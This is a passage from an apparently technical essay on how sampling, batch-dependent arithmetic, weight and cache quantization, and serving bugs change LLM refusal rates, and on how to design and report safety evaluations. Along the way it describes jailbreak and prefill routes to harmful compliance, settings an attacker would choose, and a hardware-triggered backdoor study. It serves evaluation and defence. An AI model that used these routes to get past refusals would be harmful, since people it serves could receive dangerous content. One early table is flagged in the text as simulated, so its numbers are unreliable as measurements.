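A system can be consistent in one way without being consistent in others. A greedy, batch-invariant server gives the same reply to the same prompt every time, but it might refuse a request in one wording and comply in another. A server that uses sampling might give a different reply each time and still refuse 99% of the time, week after week.

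Their safety experiment uses harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, including some disguised as fiction or role play. For each request, it compares one greedy reply with eight sampled replies and counts the sampled set as a failure if any reply in it is harmful. The last column of the table gives the share of the eight-reply failure rate that the greedy test misses.

| Model | Harmful, one greedy reply | Harmful, any of eight samples | Share missed |
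|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 19% | 45% | 58% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6% | 32% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 89% |

These figures may not be measurements. The caption of the results table refers to "our simulations", and the caption of a similar table on reasoning describes its contents as "simulated values". It is safer to read the numbers as an illustration of the argument than as failure rates for these models.

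In the last four rows, the greedy test misses an almost constant number of failures, 25 or 26 requests in every 100. These make up a larger share of all failures in the stronger models because those models fail less often overall. Joshi and colleagues conclude that greedy testing misses more of the risk in stronger models, but on these figures the strongest model is also the safest under sampling.

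The comparison changes both the decoding rule and the number of replies. If a model refuses a request under greedy decoding but complies in 10% of sampled replies, a tester who draws one sample has a 10% chance of finding the problem, while one who draws eight has a 57% chance. Most of the benefit comes from drawing more replies. Joshi and colleagues even treat a single sampled reply as equivalent to a deterministic test in their description of one figure.

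A tester can get different replies by sampling even when the server's arithmetic doesn't vary. On a deterministic server, the tester can draw eight replies with eight different seeds, find the same harmful reply that an ordinary server would have produced, and then reproduce it exactly by reusing its seed. Joshi and colleagues' definition of bitwise determinism rules out sampling, but LLM-42 and CoRun both support repeatable sampling.

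Unplanned numerical variation is also a poor way to look for rare replies. Rounding reveals alternatives only when they are nearly tied with the top token, but a safety test also needs to find less likely ones. If a refusal has a probability of 90% and a compliant opening has 10%, their logits differ by about 2.2, far more than a BF16 step of 0.125. A model using greedy decoding on an ordinary server would almost certainly refuse every time, however often the tester asked.

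The objection is therefore a strong argument against testing a model with one greedy reply, but a much weaker one against making servers deterministic. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept that exact repeatability is essential for checking software changes, for scientific audits and for some reinforcement learning.

They also argue that determinism helps attackers, because an attack that works once will work every time. This is true of a service that uses greedy decoding. But if a service samples with a new seed for each request, an attacker who repeats a prompt gets a newly sampled reply, even if the underlying arithmetic is deterministic.

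## Whether numerical differences in serving change safety behaviour

If a model is almost equally likely to begin a refusal or a compliant answer, the number of people using the server could determine which one a user gets. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often this happens. The paper combines four experiments, and the later ones supported a much narrower conclusion than the first had suggested.

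### A signal that shrank

In the first experiment, three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters used greedy decoding to answer the same prompts at different batch sizes. Some prompts tested safety, such as harmful requests and questions that invite biased answers. Others tested knowledge and reasoning as a control. If batching changes replies at random, the replies' labels should change about equally often in both groups.

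Batching seemed to affect safety more than capability. Among 31,410 scored results, safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. A smaller repeat, on prompts selected to show more changes, gave rates of 1.68% and 0.42%.

However, a program had assigned these labels, and it made many mistakes. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent flips and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as cases where the model refused both times in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. No second person checked these judgements.

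The correction also weakens the contrast with the control questions. A scoring program can easily misclassify a reworded refusal but is unlikely to misread the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test. If the capability figure needs little correction, the two rates are nearly equal, at 0.16% and 0.14%. Kadadekar does not make this comparison, and the rates may not have the same denominator.

The second experiment covered 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so batching showed no general tendency to affect safety more than capability. Between 0% and 2.39% of safety labels flipped, depending on the model. Nobody reviewed these flips by hand. If the scorer was wrong as often as in the first experiment, the highest true rate would be about 0.6%.

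Kadadekar tried to predict which models are fragile. The type of alignment training did not help. Average safety flip rates across four types differed by only 0.28 percentage points (p = 0.942), although 15 models are too few to rule out a modest effect. Output instability, the share of replies whose text changed at all with batch size, was a much better predictor. Its correlation with the safety flip rate was 0.909 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.97).

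Some of that correlation is inevitable because a label can change only if the text does. When a model often rewords its refusals, the scorer also has more chances to report a false flip. Output instability is still useful for screening because a tester can compare two texts without deciding whether either is a refusal.

Sampling changes labels far more often than batching does. Larsen found that about one prompt in five received different labels across five replies at temperature 1, over 100 times the corrected batching rate. The two experiments used different prompts and labels, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

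### Removing the cause

In another experiment, Kadadekar tested whether batch-dependent arithmetic was responsible by rerunning 55 cases in which a label had appeared to flip. Each case ran on an Nvidia H100 GPU using the serving program vLLM, once with its standard kernels and once with its batch-invariant kernels.

| Kernels | Cases | Replies whose text changed | Labels that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
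| Standard | 55 | 25 | 22 |
| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The batch-invariant result doesn't depend on the scorer, because two identical texts are either both refusals or both not. It is strong evidence that these 22 flips came from kernels whose arithmetic varies with batch size. But the 55 cases were chosen because they had already seemed to flip, so 22 out of 55 can't be used to estimate how common flips are.

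Only 15 of the 22 flips went in the same direction as before. In the other seven, a prompt that had changed from refusal to compliance now changed from compliance to refusal, or the reverse. If direction were random, 15 or more matches would occur about 7% of the time. Batching therefore seems to make the outcomes of these prompts unstable without reliably pushing each prompt towards compliance or refusal.

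The experiment covered three small models on one version of vLLM and one type of GPU. Kadadekar does not claim that the same cause explains flips on other serving stacks, in much larger models or under sampling.

### Who else is in the batch

Kadadekar also tested whether the content of other users' requests affects the safety of a model's replies. The test covered 14,250 records, with prompts run in batches of eight on a server that added and removed requests continuously. Varying the other requests in each batch had no detectable effect on the overall rate of safe replies.

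This null result rules out only a large effect. The smallest change the experiment could reliably detect was 4.7 percentage points, about 29 times the corrected flip rate from the first experiment. The server's records confirmed batch sharing in only 22.1% of cases. If requests in many of the other cases ran separately, any real effect would have been harder to detect.

A few prompts did flip, and 28 of the 31 flips went from a safe reply to an unsafe one. If the flips were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe share would be 75% to 97%, well above one half. But Kadadekar pooled the flips from three conditions, so if the same prompts flipped in each, all 31 could come from about a dozen prompts. Kadadekar concludes that the flips are too little evidence to justify sorting requests by what else is in the batch.

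Server batching is different from batch prompting, which *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines. Batch prompting puts several questions into one prompt, so the model reads them all in the same context.

### Telling noise from systematic change

Counting flips does not show whether a system has become less safe. Suppose a tester sends n prompts to two versions of a system, b replies change from refusal to compliance, and c change from compliance to refusal. Then

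share of prompts that flip = (b + c) / n

change in compliance rate = (b − c) / n

Small random errors should flip nearly tied prompts in each direction about equally often, so the counts b and c should be similar and the compliance rate should barely change. A systematic change makes one count clearly larger than the other. McNemar's test calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if each flip were equally likely to go either way.

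Large numerical errors can turn more refusals into compliant answers than the reverse, even if the errors are random. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request gives few compliant answers that could change to refusals.

In Kadadekar's 15-model experiment, 159 flips went towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. That split is much too uneven if flips were equally likely to go either way, but the composition experiment leaned in the opposite direction, towards unsafe responses. The direction seems to depend on the models tested, or possibly on errors by the automated scorers.

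*SafeStart* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts models, suggests how much numerical noise can change the overall result of a safety test. The researchers gave seven unchanged models the same 472 harmful requests with greedy decoding and repeated the runs four times with the prompts in a different order. Across 84 comparisons, the share of harmful replies never changed by more than 2.75 percentage points, or 13 requests. On a similar test, a difference of one or two points between two models could be numerical noise.

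### Rounding the weights

Kadadekar recommends checking the effect of quantization before that of batching, because the effect of quantization is much larger. Quantization means storing numbers in fewer bits, usually to save memory. Software for 4-bit quantization typically divides a model's weights into small groups and rounds each weight to one of 16 values. If the 16 values for a group run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2.

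This error of 0.034 is part of the copy and affects every request, so it is a more plausible source of systematic change than batching errors, which vary with server load. Kaya (2026) tested this on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights each in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

The experiment used greedy decoding. Kaya repeated 100 replies from each of two original models on the same setup and got identical text, so any difference between copies came from their weights or formats. In one test, the models were given the first few words of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and had to continue it. In another, they wrote their entire replies to 400 prompts designed to get around refusals. A language model judged whether the replies complied with the requests.

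The effect of 8-bit rounding looked like noise. In the first test, labels changed for 3.0% to 10.1% of requests, depending on the model, but the rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, and none of the shifts was significant. A tester who counted only label changes might have concluded that 8-bit storage damages safety.

Two of the three 4-bit copies changed systematically, in opposite directions. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of replies, up from 18.0%; 68 requests went from a harmless reply to a harmful one, and 33 went the other way. Llama-3.2-3B did not shift on that test, but its compliance with the other set of prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, as 54 prompts went from compliance to refusal and 13 went from refusal to compliance.

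The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, 15.2% compared with 9.5% for the original, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either test.

To find out whether any error of this size would have the same effect, Kaya altered the original weights in other ways. If W stands for the original weights and E for the 4-bit rounding errors, the altered models had weights

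W + aE

where a = 1 reproduces the 4-bit copy and a = −1 reverses every error. Six further models had random errors of the same overall size as the real ones. The table shows the change in the harmful or compliant share of replies, in percentage points.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, continuing a compliant opening | Llama-3.2-3B, choosing its own opening |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed (a = −1) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
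| Random, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Random, lowest to highest | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
| Half size (a = ½) | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Double size (a = 2) | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The shift grew with the size of the real error and tended to reverse when the error was reversed. The random errors averaged close to zero. Kaya concludes that the direction of the shift depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors. This explains how two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently.

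Random errors can still be harmful, however. Once a random error is built into the weights, that copy has the same shift every time it runs. Two of the Llama models with random errors moved by about seven points in opposite directions. Someone who runs one copy gets that copy's shift, even if the average across possible copies is near zero.

The size of the Qwen shift is less clear. Kaya labelled a sample of the replies by hand and estimated an increase of 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4), while the automatic judge had found 6.2. The tests cut replies off after 128 tokens, and the human labeller was more likely than the judge to count a reply as harmful if it had begun to comply by then. Both methods found an increase, but one person did all the hand labelling.

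### Why compressed models give conflicting results

Developers often check a compressed model by measuring the quality of its ordinary answers. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether this is enough to show that compression preserves refusals. The study covered 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by at least ten points.

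Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. In a GPTQ copy of a one-billion-weight Llama model, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the quality score, which measures similarity to reference answers, rose by more than eight. Rounding has no obvious way to improve a model, so the copy and the original may also have differed in some other way. The size of the fall also depends on how refusals are counted. When a language model judged the replies, the largest change in any GPTQ copy was 51 points.

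By contrast, Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format common on personal computers, changed the judged refusal rate by at most 2.73 points. Kaya also found no significant shift with this format in either case tested, although 11.5% to 15.8% of labels changed. The number of bits alone therefore does not predict the effect on safety.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures, collecting about 322,000 replies. With 4-bit AWQ quantization, the rate of successful attacks stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before quantization, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. They found that sampling was the larger risk, with up to 53% of decisions unstable at temperature 1, and that high temperature and quantization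 did not generally worsen each other's effects.

These results do not contradict Kadadekar's large losses, because the two studies tested different models and used different measures. Neither study supports a general rule that 4-bit storage is safe or unsafe.

Averages can also hide opposite changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often small models refuse harmless requests. Pooled over all the models, the rate barely differed between a 16-bit format (18.6%) and a 4-bit one (19.1%), but four individual models changed significantly, from a rise of 22.4 points in one Qwen model to a fall of 15.2 points in a larger one.

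*Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that a 4-bit format increased both deception and compliance with harmful requests in its tests, and that deception was more sensitive to quantization than refusal was.

### Rounding the server's memory

A server can also quantize numbers it produces while running, leaving the weights unchanged. It stores results for earlier tokens in an attention cache to avoid recomputing them. This cache can take up a lot of memory in a long conversation, so some operators store it in fewer bits.

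Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, using 1,894 prompts. They counted

refusals that became compliance / refusals with the ordinary cache

When vLLM stored the key-value cache in an 8-bit floating-point format, 30.3% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals changed to compliance. With another 8-bit format that keeps more significant digits, 7.1% changed. The weights stayed at 16-bit precision throughout, so checking only the model file would not have revealed the difference.

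This measure counts only refusals that became compliant replies, so some of the 7.1% could be noise, offset by compliant replies that became refusals. The larger losses are harder to explain as noise. In one test with a 4-bit cache, the same model's overall refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero.

The bit width at which refusals collapsed varied widely between models. It was 6 bits for Qwen-2.5-7B, while Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% at 4 bits, although its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was only 3% worse.

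Xu and colleagues trace the problem to how quantization spaces out the available values. If some cached numbers range from −56 to 56, others range from −1 to 1, and both use the same scale with steps of 8, every number in the smaller range becomes zero. A general measure of text quality may barely change, but refusals can depend heavily on a few such numbers. Giving each set its own scale helped some models. In others, refusals depended on the numbers with the widest ranges, and a separate scale helped much less. The researchers then kept the most sensitive layers at full precision. Their methods recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals.

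### Faults in choosing the token

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's replies worse between August and early September 2025. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer conversations, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. The other two affected how Claude generated or selected tokens on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips.

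One of the TPU faults occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply.

The other bug could remove the most likely token altogether. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes did this at temperature 0 and added a workaround. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they sometimes ranked different tokens highest. In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations.

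A fault like this could affect refusals much more than ordinary rounding could, because it doesn't need a near-tie between tokens. If the software drops a refusal opening that has a 99% probability, only a compliant opening with the other 1% is left. The effect is systematic because the fault removes the most probable token, but it looks random to a user because the same prompt may work on one request and fail on the next.

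Anthropic does not report any effect on refusals, so it is unknown whether the bugs changed them. Its usual checks include both safety evaluations and tests of ability, but the evaluations it ran did not detect the decline users reported, partly, it says, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens, moved some calculations to 32-bit numbers and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

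*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) showed with image classifiers that someone can deliberately build a model to behave differently on different hardware.

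## Which settings a safety evaluation covers

Suppose a tester sends a model the same harmful request 300 times at temperature 1, with a new seed each time, and the model refuses every time. This is good evidence that the model rarely complies with that request, at that temperature, on that server. It is much weaker evidence about the same weights at temperature 0.5, or about a 4-bit copy on a laptop.

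Testers can't try everything, so they have to decide how many replies to draw and at which settings.

### What 300 refusals can show

As with leak@k, the chance that a model with compliance rate q complies at least once in n independent draws is

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Chance of compliance per reply (q) | Seen in 20 draws | Seen in 300 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
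| 10% | 88% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 29,956 |

If all n sampled replies are refusals, Scholten and colleagues' upper bound on q, the probability of compliance, is about 3/n at 95% confidence. So 300 refusals put q below about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 refusals. One compliant reply among the 300 raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

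Larsen recommends far fewer replies, from one under greedy decoding to ten when pooling temperatures. Those numbers are meant for finding a prompt's most common label and are too small to rule out a rare one.

The bound requires independent draws. Three hundred greedy replies from a deterministic server are a single reply repeated 300 times, so they count as one draw. On an ordinary server, rounding makes some of them differ, but they are still far from independent.

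The bound also applies to only one prompt at a time. If a model had a 1% compliance rate on each of 100 prompts, about five of them would still produce 300 refusals in 300 samples by chance. For all 100 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, the tester has to loosen each one to 2.5%. Together, the 30,000 refusals bound the average compliance rate at 0.01%, but that average still allows one prompt to have a rate of 1%.

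When the aim is an average over a whole category of requests, new prompts usually help more than extra draws. With m randomly chosen prompts and n draws of each, the variance of the estimated average is

B/m + W/(mn)

where B is the variance of the compliance rate between prompts and W is the average variance between replies to the same prompt. Extra draws reduce only the W term. Suppose a model always refuses 90% of the prompts in a category and complies half the time with the rest, so that B is 0.0225 and W is 0.025. With a budget of 1,000 replies, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 prompts asked once, and 1.6 points for 100 prompts asked ten times.

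NIST AI 800-3, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a regression method for separating such sources of variation. NIST applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and reports that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. In a refusal test, an evaluator could treat temperature and serving stack as further sources of variation.

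### Greedy tests, deployed settings and sweeps

A greedy test on a deterministic server needs only one reply per prompt, so the same amount of compute can cover more prompts. It is the right test for a service that uses greedy decoding. It also works well for checking a software update, because if the server's arithmetic is batch-invariant, any difference between the greedy replies before and after must come from the update.

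If a service samples its replies, a test that uses greedy decoding can underestimate or overestimate how often the model complies. The test always misses compliant replies that are possible but unlikely. If the most likely opening is compliant, the test gets a compliant reply every time, even when most sampled replies would be refusals.

Testing only at the deployed setting estimates how often users of a service will see a behaviour. This is the right design for a hosted model, which people reach through an operator's servers, if the operator fixes the settings. The tester should use the same servers as the users, since Kadadekar's results show that small models can behave differently when the serving stack changes.

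The result of a test at the deployed setting applies only while that setting is in use. After Anthropic lowered its default top-p in 2025, earlier test results were for a decoder that customers on the default no longer used. Such a test also doesn't show how the model behaves when a customer overrides the default, where the service allows it.

A sweep repeats the test across a grid of settings. It suits open-weight models, which people can download and run at any settings they like, and hosted models whose settings customers can still choose. A sweep can miss behavior that appears only at settings it doesn't test. In the earlier example with top-p at 0.95, a sweep at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would miss the compliance that begins at about 1.56.

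The tester must also choose how to summarise a sweep. For a hosted model, a sensible figure is the average weighted by use:

(share of requests at setting 1 × q₁) + (share at setting 2 × q₂) + …

For open weights, the highest compliance rate across settings matters more than the average if the concern is deliberate misuse, because an attacker can pick the setting that works best. Suppose a model complies with harmful requests 0.1% of the time at 23 settings and 20% of the time at one other. The plain average is 0.9%, but an attacker who finds the 20% setting gets a harmful answer to one request in five.

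### Hosted models with fixed settings

Developers of the largest commercial models have been removing customers' access to sampling settings, so outside evaluators cannot test many of these models with greedy decoding or across a range of temperatures.

In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.2 because the model supports only the default value of 1. One developer attributed this to GPT-5 being a reasoning model, and another replied that this was not a valid reason. In another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user's table lists OpenAI's reasoning models as generally accepting no sampling settings, except for GPT-5.2 when its reasoning effort is "none", which is the default.

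Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1, because Google optimised the model's reasoning for that setting and lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics. Google later deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on July 21, 2026, according to the change log of Tech Dev Notes (2026). According to Google's guide to its latest models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three, and later generations will return an error. The guide gives no reason for the change.

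The guide suggests that customers who want more predictable replies use a system instruction with explicit rules. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests adjusting how much the model reasons and requiring a fixed output format. These measures may narrow the range of replies, but the decoder still samples from the resulting probabilities, so they are not equivalent to greedy decoding.

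Anthropic tightened its limits on sampling settings in stages. Claude Opus 4.1 rejected requests that set both temperature and top-p, according to Anthropic's release notes. On models released after Opus 4.6, customers can set neither top-p nor top-k, according to Anthropic's reference for its Ruby software library. Anthropic extended the limits to its cheaper, faster line in October 2026 with Haiku 5.5, which can reject requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*. AI Beat (2026) interprets the earlier change on Opus 4.7 as a deliberate move from low-level controls to broader ones, such as effort levels and token budgets.

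Even where Claude customers can still set a temperature, a sweep may cover only a limited range. AWS's *Request and Response*, a reference page for Claude on Amazon's cloud service, gives a range of 0 to 1, with 1 as the default. Customers there cannot set the temperature to 2, where several of the earlier examples showed the largest rise in compliance.

Fixed settings make the deployed-setting test more informative, because customers cannot switch to an untested temperature. They also mean that a sweep can appear to work without changing the settings. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k on Claude Sonnet 5, and the request still succeeds, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

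Suppose a tester uses such a service to try four temperatures and three top-p values, with 300 draws at each combination. The service generates all 3,600 replies at its default setting. The compliance rates will differ only by chance, and the tester may conclude that temperature has no effect on refusals. If none of the replies complies, the data put an upper limit of about 0.08% on the compliance rate at the default setting and provide no evidence about the other 11 combinations. To check for this problem, the tester can send the same prompt several times at temperature 0, using one that normally gets varied replies. If the openings still vary widely, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

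#### What still varies

Even when temperature is fixed, customers can often choose how much a model reasons before it answers. On Claude Opus 5.5, they can no longer switch reasoning off but can still adjust the effort, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Google sets the default reasoning level to medium for Gemini 3.6 Flash and minimal for 3.5 Flash-Lite. For these models, a sweep over effort levels covers settings that customers can choose.

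One model name can also refer to several serving stacks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 on its own service and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also offers a fast mode that produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second. The announcement gives fast mode's speed and price, but not its number format or batching. Testing only the standard mode on one platform covers one of several deployed configurations, and could miss faults like two in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem that affected only certain hardware.

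Operators can also add to the decoding procedure. According to Anthropic's notes for November 3, 2026, text from three Claude models carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies it as AI-generated. On Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be missing when a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Some watermarks steer the choice of tokens. If Anthropic's does, watermarked and unwatermarked text come from slightly different decoding procedures, and a customer who changes the temperature may also switch from one to the other.

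Like Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 runs behind safety classifiers that can refuse a request. The service marks these refusals and gives a category, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, so a tester can count them separately from the model's own refusals. A combined refusal rate would describe the service correctly but overstate how often the model itself refuses.

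Google and Anthropic have also stopped customers from supplying the first words of a reply on their newer models. This blocks one way of getting harmful answers, since Qi and colleagues obtained many of theirs by supplying a compliant opening. But outside testers can no longer repeat that experiment on these models, so only the developer can check how a model behaves after such an opening.

### Open weights and the cost of a sweep

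Someone who runs a model on their own machine faces none of these limits. They can raise the temperature, compress the weights, supply the opening of the model's response or write a new decoder. A developer's sweep can only sample from these choices, so it should include the settings the developer recommends, the defaults in popular software, and some settings an attacker would try.

The number of replies grows quickly. Four temperatures, three top-p values and two serving stacks make 24 combinations. With 300 draws at each, that is

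4 × 3 × 2 × 300 = 7,200 replies per prompt

For 876 prompts, the number Larsen used, the total is about 6.3 million replies. If the average reply is 500 tokens, the model has to write about 3.2 billion tokens. At $40 per million output tokens, Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2, this would cost about $126,000, compared with about $5,300 for a single combination. A small open model would be much cheaper to run, but the sweep would still cost 24 times as much as one combination.

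If one of the four temperatures is 0, top-p has no effect at that temperature. On deterministic servers, the six combinations at temperature 0 then need only two replies, one per serving stack, which reduces the total from 7,200 to 5,402.

A tester can save much more by screening first. Twenty draws at each of the 24 combinations take 480 replies, and 300 new draws at each of the three worst take another 900. The total of 1,380 is less than a fifth of the full sweep. The new draws are needed because the combination that looked worst in the screening may have been partly unlucky. Screening detects high failure rates more reliably than low ones. Twenty draws have an 88% chance of producing at least one compliant reply at a setting where the model complies 10% of the time, but only an 18% chance if the rate is 1%.

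Open weights also allow a more direct method. A tester who can read the logits needs only one run of the model to calculate the probability of every opening token at every temperature and top-p. Sampling is then necessary only for what follows. Suppose a compliant opening has a probability of one in 100,000 at temperature 1. A tester would need about 300,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Instead, the tester can read its probability from the logits, supply the opening and draw 300 continuations. If 40% of them are harmful, the chance of a harmful answer by this route is

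0.00001 × 0.4 = 0.000004

or about one in 250,000. Repeating the calculation at another temperature requires new continuations, because temperature affects those tokens as well. The method covers only the openings that the tester thinks to try, so it works best alongside ordinary sampling.

### What guidance and law ask for

Official guidance on these choices is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" and asks for comments by March 31, 2026 on a draft guide, AI 800-2. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, notes that the guide's practices are voluntary and presents the researchers' own findings on the reliability of AI agents.

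In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document. The document (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover refusal testing or other attempts to find weaknesses by attacking a system, although NAAIMES accepts that software can automate some of this work. It also does not cover how to interpret results. Testers will need another source to decide how many times to repeat a harmful request or what 300 refusals prove.

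The EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from the AI systems built on them, and it requires a model's provider to give information to companies that intend to integrate the model into a system. The transparency chapter of the Act's code of practice (European Commission, 2025) includes a commitment to keep this documentation up to date. Providers may show compliance in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from an information site on the Act.

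Decoding settings can fall on either side of this division. If a company downloads a model and builds a chatbot, the company chooses the temperature, so the setting is part of the company's system. If it uses a hosted model that accepts only the default temperature, the model's provider sets it.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code (2025) applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", and not to providers of AI systems. It nevertheless recognises that risk assessment should include the system architecture, the software around the model and the computing resources available at inference (when the model is run to produce replies), as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them. Computing resources would naturally include reasoning effort, repeated attempts and perhaps number formats. Temperature is harder to include,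 because changing it takes almost no extra computation.

The code also requires providers to draw out a model's abilities as fully as the best current methods allow, in a way that matches both the people who might misuse the model and its expected use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers by a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists computing time, rate limits, supporting software, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as example measures, but not decoding settings. If a higher temperature gives an attacker more harmful answers, though, a test at the default alone would poorly match what that attacker can do. The requirement is therefore a reason to run a sweep on models with open weights.

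The same comparison notes that tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have used pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that completes a task 20% of the time therefore has a pass@5 of 67% on that task. Refusal tests that draw only one reply per prompt are more likely to miss rare behaviour. Testers could apply the same standard to refusals by drawing five replies per prompt and counting the prompt as a failure if the model complies in any of them.

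### A minimum report

Readers can tell how far a result extends only if the tester records how it came about. They need to know the model version, the decoding settings, the seeds, the number of samples, the numerical format, the server's batching conditions, and the judge's accuracy.

Let s be the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. If the true rate of harmful replies is q, then

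flagged rate = q × s + (1 − q) × f

and solving for q gives

q = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

If a judge catches 90% of harmful replies, wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones and flags 3% of all replies in a test, the true rate of harmful replies is about 1.1%, and roughly two thirds of the flags are mistakes. Agreement between two judges is a poor substitute for these error rates. Most of the replies in Larsen's study were refusals, so the two judges would have agreed on about 71% of the replies by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62.

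A report on an invented test of an open-weight model might contain these entries:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | Exact version and file identifier; original weights, not a compressed copy |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, top-k off; tester confirmed that the software applied them |
| Reasoning and length | Medium effort; limit of 2,000 tokens per reply |
| Seeds and draws | 300 replies per prompt, seeds 1 to 300 |
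| Number format | BF16 weights and calculations; 8-bit attention cache |
| Serving stack and batching | Software version; two H100 GPUs; standard kernels; batches of up to 32 requests |
| Filters | No separate classifier; no fallback model |
| Judge | Exact version; greedy decoding; on 500 hand-labelled replies, missed 8% of the harmful ones and flagged 1% of the harmless ones |

An outside tester of a hosted model usually can't report the number format or the batch conditions. The tester should enter "not disclosed" for these and record the platform, the speed mode and the test dates, so that readers can check whether the operator has announced a change since then.

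## Whether the disposition belongs to the weights, the configured system or the outputs

A test report describes one set of weights run in one way, but people usually want to draw a broader conclusion from it, such as that the model is aligned. How far the evidence supports that conclusion depends on whether they take alignment to be a property of the weights, the configured system or the outputs. There is a serious case for each, and philosophers have debated similar choices about dice, poisons and keys.

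### The weights

In 1971, the philosopher Hugh Mellor argued that a propensity belongs to an object, such as a bent coin, which has it even while lying in a drawer. On his account, the coin shows its propensity through the chances it has when someone tosses it, such as 60% heads and 40% tails, whichever side comes up.

On a similar view of language models, the weights have a lasting disposition, and running them shows it as a distribution over replies. The prompt and decoding settings correspond to the conditions of the toss. In an earlier example, the same weights complied with a harmful request 0.01% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 1% at 1 and 9.1% at 2. A defender of the weights view would say that all three rates display one disposition, just as a glass that survives a light tap and later breaks under a hammer has not changed in between.

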